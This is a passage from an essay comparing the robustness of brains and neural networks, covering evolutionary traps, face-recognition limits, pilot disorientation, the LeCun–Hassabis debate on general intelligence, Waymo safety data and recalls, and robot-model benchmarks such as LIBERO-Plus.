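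The limited supply of recordings is a serious obstacle to testing any of this at scale. Madan and colleagues needed at least 166 milliseconds to show a monkey each picture, including the pause after it. At that rate, showing a billion pictures once would take more than five years without a break. Wang and colleagues spread the work by pooling recordings from different mice, but their core learned from about 15 hours of video, and they used it to predict neural activity, not to recognise objects. A next step would be to train such a core to recognise objects and compare its accuracy under shifts with that of a network of the same size trained on the same videos without the recordings.

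## Animals and people outside their usual conditions

Hasson and colleagues compare a network outside its interpolation zone with an animal outside its ecological niche. The comparison suggests an argument about the limits of brains that does not rely on the no free lunch theorem:

1. Natural selection favours traits for their effects in the conditions that an organism's ancestors met.
2. Brains, including their ways of learning, are products of natural selection.
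3. A trait that selection favoured in some conditions works reliably only in conditions like them.
4. Therefore a brain is robust only in conditions like those its ancestors met.

Hasson and colleagues do not set the argument out this way, but for their claim that a single architecture cannot excel in every domain, they cite *The Life of Behavior* (2019) by Alex Gomez-Marin and Asif Ghazanfar. Gomez-Marin and Ghazanfar urge neuroscientists to study behaviour in context, because an animal has a body typical of its species, a particular situation and a history. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* illustrates this with a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs. The flow of water between the hairs helps to coordinate them, so the cell's electrical signals alone do not determine how it swims. If behaviour depends this much on body and surroundings, it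 may well fail when the surroundings change, but we cannot infer from this how many different surroundings one brain can handle.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so selection can hardly have favoured reading. Yet most children can learn to read. A defender could reply that letters consist of lines and corners, which our ancestors did see. That may be true, but then what counts as "conditions like them" depends heavily on how we describe the conditions. For example, a modern kitchen is entirely new if we list the objects in it, but very old if we list regularities, such as that solid things fall when dropped and hide whatever is behind them.

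If the conditions are particular objects and places, the argument is clear, but people's ability to read is already evidence against it. The argument is more plausible if the conditions are regularities, but harder to test, because almost any success can be traced to some regularity that ancestors met. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance which regularities matter, just as they need a measure of sampling density before testing a network for direct fit.

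### Evolutionary traps

Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from animals whose surroundings have changed faster than they could evolve. An animal often cannot directly detect what matters to it, such as whether a nest site will be safe in a month's time, so it responds to a cue that used to go with the right outcome. In an evolutionary trap, a sudden change, usually caused by people, breaks the link between cue and outcome, and animals that keep following the cue survive or reproduce less well (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002, *Ecological and evolutionary traps*). *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) discusses how such traps arise. The worst are those in which animals prefer the harmful option to a better one within reach.

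In *Beetles on the bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Females of the species are large, brown and shiny, with small dents in their wing covers. The bottles were also brown and shiny, with rows of small glass bumps that reflected light in a similar way. One male stayed on his bottle even while ants were biting him.

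Suppose a male flies to the first object with the right colour and texture. In an area with ten females and no bottles, he always reaches a female. If people drop 30 equally attractive bottles there, he reaches a female only one time in four, and less often if he finds the bottles more attractive than females. His eyes and his rule are the same in both cases. The rule was good enough while nothing else there looked like a female, and a more careful one would have taken time or energy for no benefit. Networks learn shortcuts for much the same reason, since the shortcuts cause no errors on the training pictures.

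These traps show that an animal can fail badly in surroundings that look almost normal to it, but they don't show how narrow animals' robustness is. Biologists write about striking failures, such as the beetles on beer bottles, and don't publish a paper each time an animal ignores litter. Rats, pigeons and crows do very well in cities, which are also new environments. To estimate how often animals fail in new conditions, researchers would have to choose the conditions before knowing how the animals will respond, and then count the failures.

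### Upside-down and unfamiliar faces

People have perceptual failures too. Hasson and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 97% for people recognising others across different situations. But Robert Yin showed in *Looking at upside-down faces* (1969) that turning pictures upside down harms memory for faces more than memory for other things usually seen upright, such as houses. In the Cambridge Face Memory Test, which Duchaine and Nakayama introduced in 2006, people pick out a studied face from a set of three. They get roughly 80% right with upright faces and roughly 60% with inverted ones. Guessing would score 33%.

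People also find faces from unfamiliar groups harder to remember. *Thirty years of investigating the own-race bias in memory for faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined experiments on nearly 5,000 people. Participants were about 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it belonged to their own group, and about 1.6 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it belonged to another group.

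Both effects fit the niche argument, because our ancestors rarely saw upside-down faces and probably met few people from distant places. But the effects may instead come from a person's own experience. Sangrigoli and colleagues (2005) tested adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and nine. These adults recognised white faces better than Asian ones, as other French people do. Their ancestry had not changed, so the difference must have come from the faces they grew up with.

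Neural networks are useful here because they have no biological ancestors. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition*, found that networks trained to recognise faces were worse at inverted faces and at faces from less familiar groups. Networks trained on objects did not show the same pattern, even when they had seen as many faces and learned to detect them. A network trained to tell cars apart had trouble with inverted cars, and one trained on inverted faces did better with those than with upright faces.

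These results show that training on a demanding task with upright examples is enough to produce difficulty with inverted faces. They do not prove that people's difficulty comes from experience, since evolution could produce the same effect. They also support Hasson and colleagues' prediction that a face network trained without certain groups would show the other-race effect. Both effects are good evidence that brains and networks have limits related to what they have learned, but weaker evidence for the evolutionary argument. A person who recognises 60% of inverted faces is also still performing well above chance.

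### Flying without a horizon

Pilots who lose sight of the ground can fail much more completely, and here the cause is inherited. When the head starts to turn, fluid in the canals of the inner ear lags behind and bends tiny sensory hairs, which creates a feeling of turning. In a long, steady turn, the fluid catches up after perhaps 10 to 20 seconds and the feeling fades. When the pilot levels the wings, the fluid keeps moving for a while, and level flight feels like a turn in the opposite direction. A pilot who trusts this feeling will steer back into the original turn. On foot, people almost never turn steadily for that long without seeing their surroundings.

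In the *180-Degree Turn Experiment* (1954), Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron took 20 pilots flying who had not trained to fly by instruments, and blocked their view outside. All 20 lost control, after an average of 178 seconds and a range of 20 to 480. This result fits the niche argument better than the face experiments do, because the misleading signal comes from an organ that works the same way in nearly everyone.

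The pilots had instruments that showed what the aircraft was doing, but they lacked the skill to use them while ignoring their own sense of balance. After a short training course, nearly all of them could turn the aircraft around and fly back out of the simulated cloud. So whether people are robust to flying in cloud depends on whether we mean a pilot's first attempt, an attempt after training, or an attempt without instruments.

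### Recovery by learning

Goggles that turn the scene upside down make it hard at first to do even simple things, such as reach for a cup. In *The myth of upright vision* (1999), Linden and colleagues had four people wear inverting goggles for six to ten days. The participants' movements adapted quickly, but the scene never came to look upright to them. Their perception of shape from shading stayed the same, and brain scans showed no rearrangement of early visual areas.

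No ancestor wore such goggles, so the experiment counts against the niche argument if the argument is that only particular ancestral conditions matter. It is less of a problem if the argument is that regularities matter, because the goggles change every scene by the same simple rule. Goggles that rotated the scene by a random angle every few seconds would leave no stable rule to learn.

Animals can also recover by changing their behaviour. Big Think describes macaques that kept to small, selective social circles until a hurricane struck. Afterwards, many tolerated more company and formed wider networks, and these monkeys were more likely to survive. Those that did not change were much more likely to be exposed to extreme heat. The evidence is observational, so the more tolerant monkeys may also have differed in other ways that helped them. Still, it suggests that how animals fare in new conditions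 can depend on whether they adjust.

Selection itself can favour the ability to learn, though only in some conditions. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated populations of 1,000 animals, each with an inherited network of ten units that guided its choice of food. An animal can't tell directly how nutritious a food is, so it relies on a cue C, such as colour, which can take any value on a circle running from -1 to 1. The food's energy is

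$$Q(C) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{C-P}{\sigma}\right)^2\right]$$

where P is the best cue and σ, usually 0.25, sets how quickly the energy falls on either side of it. From time to time, P moves. If an animal inherits a fixed preference for the old best cue, the food it likes most loses value as follows:

| Distance that the best cue moves | Energy in the old favourite food |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% |
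| 0.25 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 28% |

A fixed preference is therefore good enough for small changes but expensive for large ones. The alternative is to spend the first part of life trying foods and adjusting the network after each one. In the model, only the four weights that lead to the output unit can change, by

$$\Delta w_j = L\,(Q - Q_p)\,x_j$$

Here Q is the food's actual energy, $Q_p$ is the energy the animal predicted, $x_j$ is the activity of the unit before the connection, and L is the learning rate. Offspring inherit L and the initial weights, but not anything their parent learned during its life.

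In Kozielska and Weissing's model, an animal gains no energy while it learns. Twenty learning steps take up 4% of a life of 500 steps but 40% of a life of 50. Learning was less likely to evolve in short-lived animals and in fairly constant environments, where inherited preferences did well enough. Where learning did evolve, performance after learning depended surprisingly little on how often or how far the best cue moved.

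Learning made the animals in this model robust to a range of environments, including ones that none of their ancestors had met. But these environments differed only in where the best cue lay, and the shape of the curve stayed the same. If smell replaced colour as the predictor of energy, adjusting the four weights could not help, because the network's only input is colour.

### Recovery with tools and other people

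People live in nearly every climate on land, which looks like strong evidence against a narrow human niche. *Defining the 'generalist specialist' niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens* (Roberts and Stewart, 2018) reviews the evidence from about 300,000 to 12,000 years ago, when people spread into deserts, tropical rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic. It calls our species a "generalist specialist" because humans as a whole occupy a very wide range of environments, while individual populations specialise in some of them, such as rainforest or high plateaus.

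Much of this breadth comes from groups rather than single brains. A person who grew up in a rainforest would not last long in an Arctic winter without warm clothing, and would be unlikely to invent it in time. Survival there depends on tools and knowledge that other people have developed over generations. Hasson and colleagues similarly argue that one brain can quickly learn what many brains have accumulated, because other people supply the right answers.

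If the human standard includes clothing, instruments and instruction, a fair test gives the network its own tools, such as software that stores notes or access to other models. If the network has to respond at once with fixed weights, the fair comparison is with people on their first attempt. The goggle wearers after a week are a better comparison for a network that developers have trained further on inverted pictures. Comparing them with a network that has had no practice could exaggerate the human lead. Most of the distorted-picture experiments tested first attempts, or something close to them, while the evidence for human adaptability comes mainly from learning and culture.

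A single network would also need much less breadth to match one human brain than to match humanity as a whole. No person can hunt seals, fly a plane in cloud and perform surgery without years of training in each.

### Simulations in which evolution generalises

Selection acts only on what has already happened, but it may still prepare a species for new conditions. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) point out in *How evolution learns to generalise* that neural networks are also trained only on past examples, yet often do well on new ones. They simulated the evolution of a gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off and so control how an embryo develops into an adult. Earlier work had shown that selection changes the connections in such a network in a way that is mathematically equivalent to a form of learning in neural networks.

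The researchers built eight target forms by combining smaller patterns. The forms can be thought of as insects with or without front wings, antennae and other parts. Only three served as targets during evolution, and the environment switched repeatedly among them. They then started the evolved network from random levels of gene activity to see which patterns it tended to produce. Before evolution, the network was equally likely to produce any of 4,096 patterns.

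A changing environment was not enough to make the network generalise. At a suitable rate of switching, development came to reproduce the three past targets, which is like memorising the training examples. If the switching was too fast or too slow, it did not capture even the structure of those. The network began to produce members of the family it had never encountered when the researchers added one of two further conditions:

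- noise in the environment, so that selection did not favour exactly the same target every time
- a cost for connections between genes, which favoured either weaker connections or fewer of them

Machine-learning researchers use both for regularisation, and too much or too little of either works badly. Favouring fewer connections worked better than favouring weaker ones when the parts of the organism varied more or less independently. Zador's genomic bottleneck would have a similar effect.

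The simulation counts against the third premise of the niche argument if "conditions like them" means the particular environments that ancestors met. Evolution prepared the simulated organisms for five environments that none of their ancestors had lived in, but all five were new combinations of the same parts as the three old ones. An environment that favoured, say, half a wing would not have been such a combination. So the result supports the version of the niche argument in which brains are robust where old regularities still hold.

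This result also differs from the robustness of a brain. Kouvaris and colleagues measured whether development tends to produce forms that selection could use in a new environment. A lineage with that tendency can adapt in fewer generations, but the tendency doesn't help an individual born with the wrong form. The simulation included no brains or individual learning. It does provide a mechanism by which a process without foresight can prepare for new conditions, and such a mechanism could in principle have shaped how brains learn.

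### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, and Hassabis heads Google DeepMind.

LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People use the term for human-level intelligence, he argued, but human intelligence is highly specialised. His main example was chess, where people do not have the memory to search through a huge tree of possible moves as a strong program does. In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), he explains that people still feel general because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many that we cannot imagine.

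Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but said generality concerns what an architecture could learn in theory. He described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying it is remarkable that people invented chess at all, and aeroplanes too, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

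LeCun is right that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Suppose each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores 10 bits, which is generous. The brain then holds 10¹⁵ bits and has at most 2^(10¹⁵) possible states. There are 2^(2⁵⁰) functions that assign yes or no to every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs, and 2⁵⁰ is about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. These functions outnumber the brain's possible states, so a brain could not represent all of them, even one at a time. However, nearly all of these functions have no pattern, so people lose nothing by being unable to represent them.

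Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines also has a gap, because being able to carry out any computation does not mean being able to learn it. A patient person with enough paper could follow the instructions of any program, but might not be able to work out the program from examples of what it does. The paper also matters because it supplies memory that the brain lacks. His claim therefore applies best to a person with tools and unlimited time, whereas LeCun is talking about what people can do within ordinary limits.

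Their chess examples also concern different things. LeCun compares people's play with that of the best possible player, while Hassabis is impressed by how many different things people can learn to do. A brain can do poorly by LeCun's measure and well by Hassabis's. Since Hassabis also accepts that finite systems specialise, much of the disagreement is about which measure should decide whether a brain counts as "general".

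### The case for specialised machines

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They write that people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks for which they evolved. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They reply to Hassabis's point about Turing machines that it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains come close to being one. Even if brains do, real people have finite memory, time and attention.

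They also cite ecological research on specialisation to argue that an organism that gets better at living in one niche often gets worse at living in others. A generalist has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They expect the same of machines, because tasks compete for a model's capacity, and training on one task can make a model worse at another. They therefore argue for using one AI system to fold proteins and another to fold laundry.

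They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a goal for the field. Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. This measures recovery by learning, so a system could score well and still fail at first exposure, which may be its only chance to respond correctly if it is controlling a vehicle.

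The ecological argument supports a trade-off but does not show how large it is, and the evidence on robustness often favours more general networks. CLIP did better on sketches than more specialised vision networks, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than such networks on rotated objects. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Many tasks that people care about share structure because they take place in the same physical world.

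The need for specialisation does not prevent a single architecture from doing many things well, if that architecture can contain specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that models which send each input to a specialised group of parameters show the need for specialisation, but developers train such a model, and people use it, as one system. The brain, which Goldfeder and colleagues call "a system of systems", has specialised areas too.

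They propose a goal beyond matching people, since it includes every task people can do and useful tasks beyond those. They leave the definition of "useful" to others. Although they deny that human intelligence is general, they evidently don't expect less of machines as a result.

### A limited brain as a target

If the niche argument is correct and people are robust only where certain old regularities hold, a network could match them by being robust in those conditions, even if it failed everywhere else. The argument therefore counts against universal robustness, but not against a network matching the brain. The more specialised the human brain is, the less a network has to do to match it, so this half of Hasson and colleagues' claim makes their forecast easier to fulfil.

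Human robustness has limits, but it can still be very hard to match. People handle an enormous number of objects, voices and situations, and they can also adapt to inverting goggles or instrument flying. A network that matched people on a fixed list of conditions would fall behind as soon as people learned to handle a new one.

To match the brain's robustness, a network also has to work in the conditions where people do. It can handle an equally wide range of conditions and still fail in some of these, as when it beats people on the stickers in *LAION-C* but fails to recognize a chair seen from below. The niche argument does not apply to the chair, because recognizing ordinary objects from odd views is well within the human range.

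The range of conditions a network can handle is easier to change than that of a species. Beetles can evolve to ignore bottles only if males that ignore them leave more offspring over many generations. But developers can collect the kinds of pictures a network is known to fail on and train it on them within weeks. This works only for failures that someone has noticed, and many are noticed only once the network is in use.

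## Self-driving cars and robots in unfamiliar places

A laboratory test includes only the shifts its designers thought of, but a car on a public road also encounters power cuts, floods and police officers directing traffic by hand, sometimes on the same day. Driving also provides a human benchmark, because people drive on the same streets and the police record many of their crashes. But nobody can rerun a day on the road with only one thing changed.

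Much of the public record concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

### A niche set by engineers

Waymo's cars drive themselves only in areas and conditions that the company has approved, which engineers call the operational design domain. Within this domain, the system has to handle all of the driving and, if something fails, bring the car to a safe stop without human help. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains this arrangement in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

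The domain is like a species' niche, except that it records what engineers believe their system can tolerate, and they can be wrong. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep, but the car only slowed down and did not stop. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek and that crews recovered it four days later. In Austin, other Waymo cars stalled on a flooded street, and people drove around them.

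Waymo responded on the day of the San Antonio accident by restricting where its cars could drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads that might flood. This protected the cars within hours but did not make them any better at judging water.

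Engineers also can't list everything that might happen inside a domain. They can specify streets, speeds and weather, but the traffic lights on an approved street may still fail in approved weather. Several of the failures below involved events that engineers hadn't listed.

### Crash rates on city streets

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless ("rider-only") cars over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, comes from Waymo's own safety research. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the driverless cars had 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

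Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | -95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | -82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | -82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | -95% |

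In the first row, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than the human benchmark predicts, or about 3 instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction would be at least about 85%. The row doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

The gain also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

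The researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo's cars used, leaving out freeways. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a single collision between two human drivers belongs in both drivers' records.

They then adjusted the human benchmark for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, they average 2.8. If Waymo's cars do 70% of their driving there, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. The adjustment matters because human crash rates vary so much by location. The benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's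 rates are 0.56 and 0.67.

Government researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the benchmark for injury crashes includes an upward correction. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The other three rows have no such correction.

Waymo acknowledges that it could not match its cars and human drivers by time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is therefore better suited to judging whether replacing today's drivers would prevent injuries than to comparing the cars with the brain, because a drunk driver is a poor example of what human vision can do. According to Hawkins (2026), some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

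Insurance claims data address part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people in the newest cars, which have modern driver aids. Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco, but it had only about a million driverless Waymo miles, while people have one serious-injury crash in nearly five million miles at the benchmark rate above.

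*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks the pattern without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If one type of crash falls by more than crashes overall, it makes up a smaller share of the total. The results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's, though the method can't show whether crashes overall became rarer.

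It therefore seems well supported that self-driving cars are much safer than the average driver on ordinary city streets, though how much safer is uncertain. But the crash rates are averages over all the conditions the cars met, and rare conditions hardly affect them. If one mile in 10,000 were driven in some unusual condition, and a car crashed there 100 times as often as people do on average, this would add only 1% of the average human crash rate to the car's overall rate. Most of the failures below would not appear in the crash rates at all, because they caused delays or broke traffic laws without injuring anyone.

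### Failures in rare conditions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Police directed traffic at some intersections, and Waymo suspended its service.

The cars had encountered single dark traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sends a request to a remote centre for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than people could answer them, and cars waited in the road. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which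 is hard to sort out if remote staff deal with each car separately.

The unfamiliar condition was the number of dark lights, so testing the software on one dark intersection at a time would have missed the problem. Human drivers were also stuck in heavy congestion, but they did not all need permission to move from the same few people. Waymo's fix was software that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with less delay.

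A software change made Waymo's self-driving cars less safe around school buses, even though buses were a familiar sight. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes wrongly classified a stopped Waymo car as an obstacle to the school bus, and the car drove on past the flashing lights. Police issued 12 citations for this. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in November and announced a recall in December.

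The update did not end the problem. School Transportation News reports that Austin's school district counted five more violations after Waymo's assurance of 5 November and demanded that the cars stay off the road at school times. Waymo refused, and the district later lent it seven buses for testing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator began investigating whether the remedy was adequate a year after the update, because most known incidents had happened after it. Waymo says it has received no such citations since March 2026.

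An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how hard it can be to attribute a failure to the machine. NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Ordinary drivers erred too, with five other vehicles passing the bus while it was loading children.

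Another weakness is failing to retain an officer's hand signal for a few seconds after recognising it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A person would normally remember the instruction for as long as the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its software for such situations on 6 November.

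Closed freeway lanes have proved harder. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall after several cases in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into roadworks. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another case, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision. California nevertheless barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed a recall over closed lanes in November.

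As after the flood, the immediate response was to shrink the operational design domain. Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, and without knowing how often they do, it's impossible to tell from eleven incidents how much worse the cars are. But the benchmark leaves out freeways, so the crash figures above don't show that the cars are safe there.

Cars in a fleet share software, so both improvements and faults can spread quickly. Waymo installed its November school-bus update in every affected car in under two weeks, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. But one faulty release also introduced the same flaw in thousands of cars at once.

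### A network with help

None of these records shows how well a neural network performs on its own. Waymo's cars carry several kinds of sensor and use detailed maps, and remote staff can advise them. When a car crosses a dark intersection, it may be relying on its network, a rule that engineers wrote, or advice from a remote worker. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how much companies use remote operators.

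Waymo also chooses where and when its cars run. The cities in its comparison get hardly any snow, and the company can suspend service during floods or power cuts. People keep driving on those days, and their crashes count towards the human benchmark. Such days are probably too few to explain a reduction of 82%, but the record therefore leaves out the hardest conditions for the cars.

Researchers could compare the network with a brain more directly by sending a car into a town for which it has no map, with cameras as its only sensors and no remote help. A human driver new to the town could make the same trip. Researchers would learn more about whether the network matches the brain, in the four senses of "match", than they would from another hundred million miles on mapped streets, but running the test among real pedestrians could be dangerous.

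### Robots in new homes

Household robots come somewhat closer to such a test. Many now use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera pictures and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. The company Physical Intelligence built one called π0.5. According to *π0.5* (2025), all the experiments took place in settings that were not in the training data. The researchers used mock homes for repeatable measurements and three real homes for the most realistic trial. They also varied the number of places in the training data, which bears directly on the value of rich data.

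Three homes are a small sample, and a new home changes many things at once. If a robot drops a plate there, the cause could be the lighting, the position of the sink or the plate itself. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) separates such causes by changing one thing at a time in a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. These are the success rates of two versions of OpenVLA, an openly available model:

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
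|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Noise in the picture | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Position of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT could evidently do most of the tasks, since it succeeded 93.3% of the time against a new background, but its success rate fell to 31.9% when the arm started in a different position. *LoopVLA* (2026), which uses the same test, distinguishes low-level changes in appearance, such as lighting, from higher-level ones, such as viewpoint and the arrangement of the scene. The newer OpenVLA model mostly performed better under the first kind. Results for photographs were similar, with networks more robust to many surface changes in a picture than to an object turned to an odd angle.

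The score for changed instructions is harder to interpret, because a model that ignores the instruction and repeats what it learned to do in that scene will still succeed when only the wording changes. To rule this out, a test has to keep the scene the same and ask for a different action.

Scores have risen quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model scored 87.8% over all the changes, 2.1 points above π0.5, and 98.2% on the original tasks. It scored 96.2% with a changed starting position, the condition that OpenVLA-OFT handled worst. The model achieved this without the large-scale training on robot data that several of its rivals had. Its training gives more weight to errors in directions that respond to the robot's actions. As in the experiments that mixed two training objectives, a better objective provided some of the robustness that one might have expected only from richer data. Changes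 of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved, according to the paper.

Self-driving fleets largely avoid changes in camera placement because engineers mount the cameras in the same places on every car. A household robot can't rely on a consistent viewpoint if it moves around or its owner installs it on a different shelf. People can still find a cup as their viewpoint changes with every step, but they use their own eyes and hands. A fair comparison between people and models on LIBERO-Plus would require people to steer the simulated arm using only its camera images, after practising on the same demonstrations as the models.
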